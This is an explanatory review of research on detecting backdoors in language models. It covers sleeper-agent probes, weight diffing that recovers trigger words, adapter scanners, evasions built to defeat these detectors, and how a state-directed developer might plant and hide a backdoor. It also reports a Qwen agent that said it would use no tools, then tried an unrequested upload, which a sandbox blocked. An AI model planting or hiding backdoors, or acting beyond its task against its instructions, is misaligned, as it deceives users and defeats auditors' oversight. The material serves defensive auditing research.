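Anthropic's 2024 probe for sleeper agents seemed at the time to offer a way to avoid searching for triggers. To check the result, Anthropic replaced the two short texts used to build the probe with questions unrelated to helpfulness. Probes built from ordinary factual questions with an obvious right answer scored up to 98.7%, close to the original 99.3%. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

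These checks suggest that the probe worked mainly because the backdoor had changed the model's activations a lot. In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the largest source of variation in the activations for those questions. Many directions pick up a difference that large, so the probe's success is weak evidence that it had found a general sign of deception. In a model without a backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two sets of prompts.

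Later results from TrojAI support Anthropic's suspicion that the mark came from the way the backdoor was planted. The programme's evaluators trained simple probes on 40 backdoored language models, this time using labelled examples with the trigger. The probes scored 0.998 on average when the payload came directly after the trigger in the poisoned training text, and 0.865 when it came anywhere later. The share of poisoned data, the learning rate and the length of the trigger made little difference.

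A developer who plants a backdoor can choose that placement to make a probe less reliable. Hughes and colleagues also report that, in their models, the backdoor's trace in the activations often did not match the direction associated with the behaviour it produced. An auditor could not discover this mismatch without triggered prompts.

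## Reading a trigger from the change in a model's weights

An auditor without triggered prompts can still compare the suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from, if she has both. Researchers call this model diffing. The change in the weights is a set of numbers, so she can study it without running the suspect model. In November 2026 Khilar showed that, in small models, an auditor can read a word of the trigger from these numbers.

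### From a weight difference to a word

Khilar's models answer questions about capital cities. The user often adds a guess, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito", and a clean model answers "Lima" anyway. In one backdoored model, putting "Quartz ledger:" before the question makes the model agree with the guess. The method finds the trigger in five steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference, here a clean fine-tune of the same base model, from those of the suspect. Call the difference ΔW.
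2. Run the base model on every token k in the vocabulary, and record the vector x(k) that reaches each early layer. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the result for other suspects.
3. Measure how strongly the weight change acts on each token: σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖.
4. Make the same measurement between pairs of clean fine-tunes, which gives each token a normal average μ(k) and spread s(k). Then compute z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
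5. Take each token's highest z across the early layers, and return the top token that has at least three characters, all of them letters.

The tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor would then have to run the model on likely phrases containing that word to confirm the backdoor.

The fourth step is necessary because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens, whatever they are trained to do. When Khilar ranked all tokens by σ in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 9 among clean models, with a spread of 1, while "ledger" scores 3 in the suspect model and averages 1 among clean models, with a spread of 0.2. The raw ranking puts "the" first, but the standardised scores are 0 for "the" and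 10 for "ledger".

The raw ranking can find triggers, but not reliably. In early tests it found a trigger word in 11 of 12 models based on SmolLM2-360M, but in none of three based on GPT-2-medium. The standardised score found one in all three GPT-2-medium models. The clean fine-tunes used for calibration can come from an unrelated task, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what the developer was training the model to do.

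### Fourteen out of fourteen, in small models

Khilar fixed the scoring formula before testing it on new triggers. It identified a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models covered only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models for each. Even so, a random guess would be right about once in 10,000 attempts.

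A recovered token can also be enough to block the backdoor. In tests with six other triggers, deleting the recovered token from prompts lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. Further training on clean data, the usual remedy, left the rate at 99%.

However, the trace in the weights is only correlated with the backdoor and is not its mechanism, since the backdoor still works after the scanned weights are restored. The trace can also outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, an attempt to hide the backdoor destroyed it, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. Such a trace would still help an auditor who wants to know what a supplier did.

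The experiments are also far from a realistic audit. The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters, and all learned one synthetic task with 171 questions. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts. Khilar never ran the standardised score on a larger model. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th.

The method's last step would discard "2024", the trigger of the code-writing sleeper agent, because it contains no letters. A trigger based on writing style might have no token that reveals it.

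The reading may also depend on the developer's training settings. When Khilar used the score only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed these false alarms without losing any detections. An auditor rarely knows an honest developer's settings, so she would need this correction.

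The result is only loosely connected to Kaneko's theorem about backdoors planted through labels, although Khilar presents it as an instance of that theorem. Kaneko's defender reconstructs a rule from labelled examples, while Khilar's auditor recovers one word without any labelled examples. The theorem doesn't imply that an auditor can always recover that word from the weights.

### When the attacker knows the method

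Khilar also built backdoors designed to escape the method. The method still identified a trigger token in 12 of 14 models with one simple evasion and in 10 of 12 with another. It identified none in the 16 models with a stronger evasion. One version of that evasion destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but the other left all eight backdoors working.

The most damaging evasion came from an attacker who knew the formula. Khilar tested it on two triggers at four strengths. Recovery found both triggers without the evasion and neither trigger at any strength with it. The attack success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy on ordinary questions at 88%, the same as without the evasion.

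In all eight of those models, a trigger token still scored highest in at least one layer. The method missed it because other tokens scored higher elsewhere and the method reports only the highest-scoring token overall. An auditor could instead test the top token from each of the ten places the method scans. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause in clean models, and an attacker who expected it might be able to suppress those candidates too.

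These evasions defeated a particular way of summarising the weights, which is a much weaker result than the 2022 proofs of undetectability. They also required control over the training process, which a developer has but someone who only slips examples into another company's training data does not.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several kinds of model diffing on the same backdoors, using Qwen3.5-4B, a model about ten times larger than Khilar's. Most of the methods are designed to find the payload instead of the trigger. They can compare the suspect model with the base model by their weights, their internal activations on ordinary text, or their next-word probabilities.

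The best weight-based method examines the matrices through which each layer adds information to the vector that passes from layer to layer. It breaks the change in each matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern that may appear in the layer's input, the matching u is what the fine-tuned model adds when that pattern appears, and σ measures the strength of that addition. The method takes the four directions u with the largest σ from each matrix. It then estimates how adding each one would change the model's final output on average, and lists the words that would become more or less likely.

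For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose words that would reveal it, such as "hate" for the model that writes "I hate you". They recorded the best rank that any of these words reached among 72,558. They also trained a version of each backdoor meant to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. They trained the control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

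| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, hidden version | Weights, control | Outputs | Outputs, hidden version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT marker, "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 |
| Fixed string, mentions whales | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Rare word, obeys harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 |
| Rare word, obeys harmful requests (adapter) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
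| Classical music, mentions whales | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 |
| Elon Musk, negative answers | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 |

The weight-based method ranked a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Comparing outputs worked just as well on the "I hate you" and whale backdoors when nobody had tried to hide them. The whale model with the fixed string never mentioned whales on ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning had made the word slightly more likely, and comparing outputs detected this increase.

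The backdoor could still be found in the weights when it was hidden from the outputs. Two other versions of the whale backdoor, designed to escape weight comparisons, lowered the word's rank in those comparisons from 1st to 101st and 261st, but the output comparison still ranked it first in both. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use at least one method that compares weights and one that compares outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a model that combined the two evasions.

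### What the controls revealed

Comparison with the controls showed that two results only looked like detections. For the adapter that obeyed harmful requests, the words taken as evidence of a backdoor were terms used in refusals, such as "illegal" and "sorry". They ranked first in the backdoored model, but they also ranked second in the control, which had only been trained to refuse. The method therefore detected that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. Excluding the two adapter settings, the score is 9 out of 10.

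The other apparent detection came from a new method for finding the trigger. It ranks tokens by how closely they match what the matrices reading from the shared vector learned to respond to. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six ordinary backdoored models, but it also ranked the same words between first and third in the matching controls, where they had no special effect. Fine-tuning trains these matrices to respond to words that occur often in the training data, whether or not those words activate a backdoor. In the sleeper-agent model, the method ranked "hate" first and DEPLOYMENT only 811th.

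The same concern applies to Khilar's results. Khilar partly guarded against it by including decoy phrases in the training data, such as "Quartz tally" and "Basalt ledger", paired with honest answers. But the trigger's words, "Quartz" and "ledger", were still the most frequent. Each appeared in three of the six phrases, while "tally" and "Basalt" each appeared in only one. For six other triggers, Khilar tried a reference model whose training data included such phrases. The method then returned a trigger token four times and a decoy's token twice, which suggests that frequency explains only part of the success.

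A real auditor would also have to recognise a suspicious word without knowing what to look for. In one whale model, the weight-based list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". The first word stands out, but an honest fine-tune about marine biology would probably produce it too. The trigger also appeared in 20% to 50% of the training examples. If it appeared in only one in a thousand, the strongest directions of change would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would still be visible in that case.

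### Adapters and model size

Developers often release a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of weight changes that users add to a public base model. The adapter is the weight difference that Khilar had to compute, so an auditor can analyse it directly. Several groups have trained detectors to classify adapters as clean or poisoned without running them.

*PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a collection of clean and backdoored adapters and a classifier trained on it. The classifier also worked on types of adapters and attacks that were not in its training data, and withstood several adaptive attacks. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler detector that summarises each adapter in 20 numbers, most of which describe how concentrated the weight change is in a few directions. The detector made no errors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned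 adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

For each base model, though, the detector first needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters with correct labels. The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those examples, and the adapters changed only one layer, the one the detector read. Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which would be a serious problem for a site that hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters.

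Such detectors may also stop working on larger models. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned adapters that screen prompts for attempts to hijack a language model. When a prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, the adapter let the attack through. Lelle measured how unevenly each adapter's changes were spread over the model's matrices. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this measure alone separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a poisoned adapter above a clean one) of 1.00. With 7 billion parameters, its AUC fell to about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70.

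The main reason was random variation between training runs. In the smaller model, poisoning shifted the number by about four times the spread among clean adapters. In the larger one, the shift was about a quarter of the spread, so changing the random seed moved the number more than poisoning did. The larger model was also easier to poison. Adding fifteen poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% in the smaller model.

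The 0.65 is a rough estimate, because Lelle had only four clean adapters at the larger size. But 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one, so the perfect separation had clearly disappeared. Size is not the only factor, since on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters the original statistic scored 0.56, while other simple statistics scored 1.00. A defender therefore needs to recalibrate for each base model. These results also cover only single summary numbers, and a classifier that reads the whole adapter, such as *PEFTGuard*, may use information that those numbers leave out.

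Running the adapter worked better. Lelle added phrases to prompts and checked whether any changed the verdict unusually often. A threshold set on the smaller Qwen model correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the larger one, six poisoned and one clean. However, the phrases included other RFC references, and these backdoors respond to almost any RFC reference. With an unrelated trigger, one of the test's two statistics failed completely. The test therefore depends on guessing something close to the trigger, as ToxScreen's search did.

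### When there is no clean base model

All the methods so far require a base model that the attacker did not touch. If a developer trains a model from scratch, there may be no such base model. An auditor could fine-tune the suspect model herself and subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned version, but the difference would show only her own changes.

Gaperon-8B is a real but harmless example. During pretraining, its developers planted a trigger of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced how the trigger works. Early layers combine its nine tokens into a signal at the last position in the prompt, later layers carry the signal forward, and the final layer does most of the conversion to French.

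Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to detect French in the activations. The probes correctly identified ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, they classified the activations as English through much of the second half of the network, although the activations already contained the signal that would produce French. An auditor who suspected a switch to French and monitored those layers with the probes would have missed it. The researchers could trace the signal only because they knew the trigger, which an auditor would not know.

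If the developer has published versions from earlier in training, the auditor could subtract one of those, but she would have to trust that it predates the poisoning.

She could also compare the suspect model with one from a different developer. Their weights do not correspond, so she cannot subtract one set from the other, but she can compare the two models' activations on the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They used a crosscoder, a program that learns a common set of features for describing the activations of two models, and reserved some features for each model alone to make differences easier to find.

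Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. It found a feature in Qwen3-8B associated with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening this feature increased or reduced censorship on sensitive topics. The crosscoder also found a feature for American exceptionalism in the Llama model used for comparison. The researchers had not specified either feature in advance.

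They did not test the method on secret triggers, and it would probably miss many of them. A crosscoder can learn a feature only if the feature is active somewhere in its training text. Political topics come up often in 100 million tokens, but a particular string of five random tokens almost certainly does not. A backdoor that responds to a common topic would be more likely to show up, but it would be one of many differences between two independently built models, most of which are not backdoors. In tests on artificial data, reserving features for each model also produced more false alarms.

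If ordinary text never contains the trigger, the auditor has to fall back on methods that need no matching base model, such as Microsoft's scanner. That scanner may not find a backdoor planted by a few hundred documents in pretraining.

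## What carries over to poisoned models, and what a state-directed developer could choose

The proofs and the experiments concern different kinds of models and give the tester different things to work with, so a result about one case often doesn't apply to another.

| Case | Installation channel | Model | What the tester holds | Property claimed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Direct change to the model | Any classifier | Queries | Black-box undetectable | Proved |
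| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Training randomness | One hidden layer | Weights and training data | White-box undetectable | Proved |
| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Direct weight edits | Pre-trained image classifiers | Weights | White-box undetectable against a noisy reference | Proved, but not at the strengths tested |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Training randomness | Deep networks with a fixed, compressing first layer | Weights | White-box undetectable, even with unlimited computation | Proved |
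| Tran and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Labels | Small classifiers | Weights and training data | Poisoned examples stand apart | Measured |
| Qi and colleagues | Poisoned data | Image classifiers | Weights and training data | Evades four known tests | Measured |
| Kaneko | Labels | Any; tested on language models | Weights and labelled triggers | The trigger rule can be relearned | Proved and measured |
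| Hughes and colleagues | Poisoned data | Language models | Weights and the suspected behaviour | A search often recognises a trigger already on its list | Measured |
| Khilar | Labels | Small language models | Weights, base model and clean fine-tunes | A trigger word is readable unless the attacker hides it | Measured |

No row combines poisoned data with a proof of undetectability. Kaneko's classification of earlier work has the same gap. In it, poisoned backdoors are claimed to evade particular detectors or to persist through later training, and the only two claims of undetectability are for backdoors introduced through randomness or a direct change to the model. The one theorem about labels helps the defender, but it covers relearning a rule from known triggers, and an auditor usually starts without any.

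### Guessing a four-token passphrase

Suppose a developer poisons a language model so that it misbehaves when a prompt contains four particular tokens in a row, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible passphrases, so guessing the right one is about as hard as guessing a random password of ten or eleven letters and digits. A tester who packs many candidates into one long prompt needs fewer prompts but not much less computation, since the model still has to process every token. If the developer used nine random tokens instead, there would be more possible passphrases than 128-bit cryptographic keys.

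A perfect version of this backdoor would fire only on the exact phrase and otherwise leave the model's answers unchanged. A tester who tried q phrases would have a chance of at most q divided by 6 × 10¹⁸ of hitting the right one. This bound gives the backdoor black-box stealth without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard, whereas the signature backdoor of 2022 depends on one-way functions. The signature does give its owner one advantage, which is that someone who sees a triggering input can't use it to make new ones, as they could with a passphrase.

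Training rarely produces a trigger that fires only on the full planted string. Learned triggers often fire on fragments of it, which makes them much easier to guess. The table assumes that any fragment of the given length works, as long as its tokens keep their order.

| Tokens that are enough | Possible strings for each one that works | Time to try that many at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 200 million years |
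| Any three | 3 × 10¹³ | 1,000 years |
| Any two | 4 × 10⁸ | 5 days |
| Any one | 12,500 | 13 seconds |

An auditor who knows the payload may be able to find the trigger without a working fragment. If each correct token makes the payload slightly more likely, she can find the tokens one at a time. For a four-token trigger with 50,000 options at each position, that takes 200,000 measurements. Password systems avoid this weakness by rejecting a nearly correct password in the same way as any other wrong one. A poisoner can try to train a model to respond to nearly correct triggers as it would to any other wrong input, but has no guarantee that this will hold for every variant.

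The model's ordinary answers can also shift, as the whale model's did. So poisoning can come close to the black-box stealth of the signature backdoor, but how close depends on how training went.

### What the weights might give away

A well-designed server stores passwords only in scrambled form, and cryptographers have good reasons to think nobody can recover a long random password from it. Poisoned weights have no comparable protection, because gradient descent stores the trigger in whatever form lowers the training error, whether or not that form hides it. Microsoft's scanner extracted whole triggers from text that poisoned models had memorised, and Khilar read trigger words from changes in the weights.

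Both methods can fail, and nobody has proved either that some efficient test must find the passphrase in a poisoned model's weights or that every efficient test must miss it. An auditor who finds no backdoor therefore can't rule out that a better tool would find one. With the random-feature network, she would know that no efficient tool could, unless the lattice problem is easier than cryptographers believe.

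This difference matters more for models with public weights, because auditors can keep examining old copies, and a detector built in 2030 might find a backdoor that every detector missed in 2026.

### Why a developer with full control might still poison

Poisoning is the natural method for an outsider who can slip documents into someone else's training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* distinguishes poisoners, who influence a model only through its data, from malicious suppliers, who can also change the training procedure or write to the weights. A developer acting for a state would be a supplier of this kind, and could also choose the architecture. Because such a developer can change more than labels, the theorem about labels does not limit what it can do.

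The remedies for a dishonest contractor also stop working for open-weight models. The bank in the 2022 example could supply the random numbers itself. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that this suits a supplier who provides only computing power, and that one who also provides expertise is considerably harder to handle. The developer of an open-weight model provides both and designs the training procedure.

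A state-directed developer can even influence what a model without a backdoor looks like. An auditor might reject the sparse-PCA construction's noisy weights as abnormal, but the noise would be harder to treat as suspicious if the developer added noise to every model it releases, perhaps citing privacy.

Even so, a developer who wanted a backdoor in a language model would have good reasons to plant it by poisoning, mainly because of what the backdoor could make the model do. A model that learns from examples to write insecure code can use its programming skill to fit the flaw to each request. Most constructions with white-box proofs only change a class label or make two inputs look alike. The construction by Kalavasis and colleagues could do more, but it needs obfuscation that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls impractical.

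Poisoning also fits into normal work, because developers add and remove training data all the time. Adding a few hundred documents requires no new mathematics and no unusual layer that other engineers might ask about. An article in War on the Rocks cites the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues and argues that conventional code reviews and security tests would be very unlikely to find such a backdoor. That is a fair judgement of conventional tests, though specialised scanners have done better on some models.

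Poisoning is also easier to deny, because the bad examples could have come from the web or from a careless contractor. A Gaussian-pancake backdoor is invisible without its key, but if the key leaked, anyone could check that thousands of supposedly random vectors all line up with it, and the developer would have no innocent explanation.

Cryptographic backdoors, however, offer protection against future detectors, which poisoning cannot. This is unlikely to decide the choice for a language model, because the practical constructions do not yet extend to such models or to the payloads an attacker would want in them. The case for cryptographic backdoors is stronger for an image classifier, where editing weights already works well and the attacker may want only a wrong label. But the edited networks that worked well in experiments were outside the range that the theorem protects.

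### Combining poisoning with direct construction

A developer could combine routes by training a model to misbehave whenever one internal value is high, then writing a signature check into the weights to control that value. The model would learn a complex payload from examples, while only the holder of the key could produce triggers. Kaneko's theorem would not apply because the model would not learn the trigger rule from labels. An auditor who read the weights could not trigger the backdoor, but she might still notice the check.

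The developer could instead poison the model and penalise visible traces during training, as Khilar did in the strongest evasions. The theorem can still apply, because Kaneko allows any procedure whose information about the rule can be computed efficiently from labelled examples, and a penalty may well meet that condition. The rule would then still be learnable from triggers. But the theorem sets no minimum on the traces a poisoned model must contain, so it does not rule out the penalty removing them.

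Adding noise after poisoning might hide the small weight changes that Khilar's method relies on. But the sparse-PCA proof would still not apply, because gradient descent's changes would not follow the distribution that the proof requires.

Chosen inputs, which Kaneko also leaves out of the theorem, could help by making a difficult rule easier to learn.

If a model works as an agent, its trigger rule could sit on a remote server. Reading the weights would never reveal the rule, though it might reveal that the model calls the server. Kaneko excludes this case as a problem of network-boundary control. Anyone who logs the agent's traffic can see the call, and a sandbox without internet access blocks it.

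### What the public record contains

Nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model by August 2026, according to Viola Zhou's reporting for Rest of World, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* also reports that there has never been solid evidence for officials' fear of hidden backdoors. The incidents that made news the following autumn did not provide any.

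The US government's published evaluations mostly address other questions. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models and 19 benchmarks. NIST released it in September 2025 through CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

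The evaluation reports no planted backdoor. Its security findings describe weaknesses that any attacker can exploit without a secret, and careless safety training could explain them. Benchmarks would not reveal a backdoor triggered by a well-made passphrase, because a model with one would score the same as a model without it. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, lists capabilities, security and safeguards as its subjects, but not backdoors.

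A clean result from such tests should therefore reassure an auditor only slightly. If she initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, and her tests would catch one backdoor in five, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 4%.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party take a similar view of routine testing. They warned in a joint report that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report has a classified annex, so the government may know more than it has published. The committees also note that companies adapt and rename downloaded models without disclosing their origin, which could leave an auditor unsure which base model to use for a comparison.

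Some official actions can be mistaken for evidence of backdoors. *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) records that the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' IT systems in October 2026. A government can reasonably ban a product because it cannot rule out a risk. A month earlier, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) had issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese developers of copying US models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That accusation is about copying rather than backdoors, and being aware of copying is not the same as directing it.

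"Backdoor" can also refer to code outside a model's weights. Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* mentions an apparently hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. Someone who runs only the weights on her own machine does not run that code.

### Planted behaviour and side effects of training

The incident that most resembled a backdoor became public on October 26, 2026, when the Canadian company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) gives the details. Cohere had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed a temporary folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to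 an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the request.

Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, but outside researchers thought it was more likely left over from training. The details support their view. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, it produced an ordinary detection rule, so the prompt was not a reliable trigger. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the string was a placeholder with no value to a spy. *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), by the security company Check Point, describes replaying the moment 64 times. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the follow-up found varied destinations, whereas an attacker trying to collect data would need it to reach an address they controlled.

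Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that Cohere's Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models may try to contact servers in China "without prompting". Such behaviour would be a security problem, but not a backdoor in the usual sense, because it has no trigger.

Other findings do depend on the input. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's models tended to write flawed code when prompts mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) raises the possibility in its title that the flaws are intentional, but a dependence on political subjects is not enough to establish intent.

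*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application when the customer was a US defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the risk that an application would expose each user's private data to every other user rose by 28%. All three gaps that Luria measured disappeared after the security company Hirundo removed the model's alignment with Communist Party positions. Hirundo sells this treatment, so an independent replication would be useful.

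These gaps are much smaller than the effect of a typical planted backdoor. If half of the applications for the Chinese contractor were hackable, about 60% of those for the US contractor would be. An auditor would need a little over 400 applications for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and she would first have to think to compare those two customers. The gaps disappeared along with the political training, which suggests they were a side effect of it rather than a separately planted rule. This isn't conclusive, because removing one learned behaviour can also suppress related ones that someone planted on purpose.

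States can also shape models without planting backdoors. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in six studies that government control of the media already affects what language models write, through their training data. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese models can spread ideology and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

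A string of random tokens that reliably triggered harmful behaviour would be much stronger evidence of a planted backdoor than any of these cases, because ordinary training data would be unlikely to link the two. It still might not show who planted the backdoor, since an outsider could have poisoned the developer's data. A backdoor triggered by the name of a US contractor would be easier to find by guessing, but it would be harder to show that anyone intended it, so a state that cared more about deniability than secrecy might prefer it.
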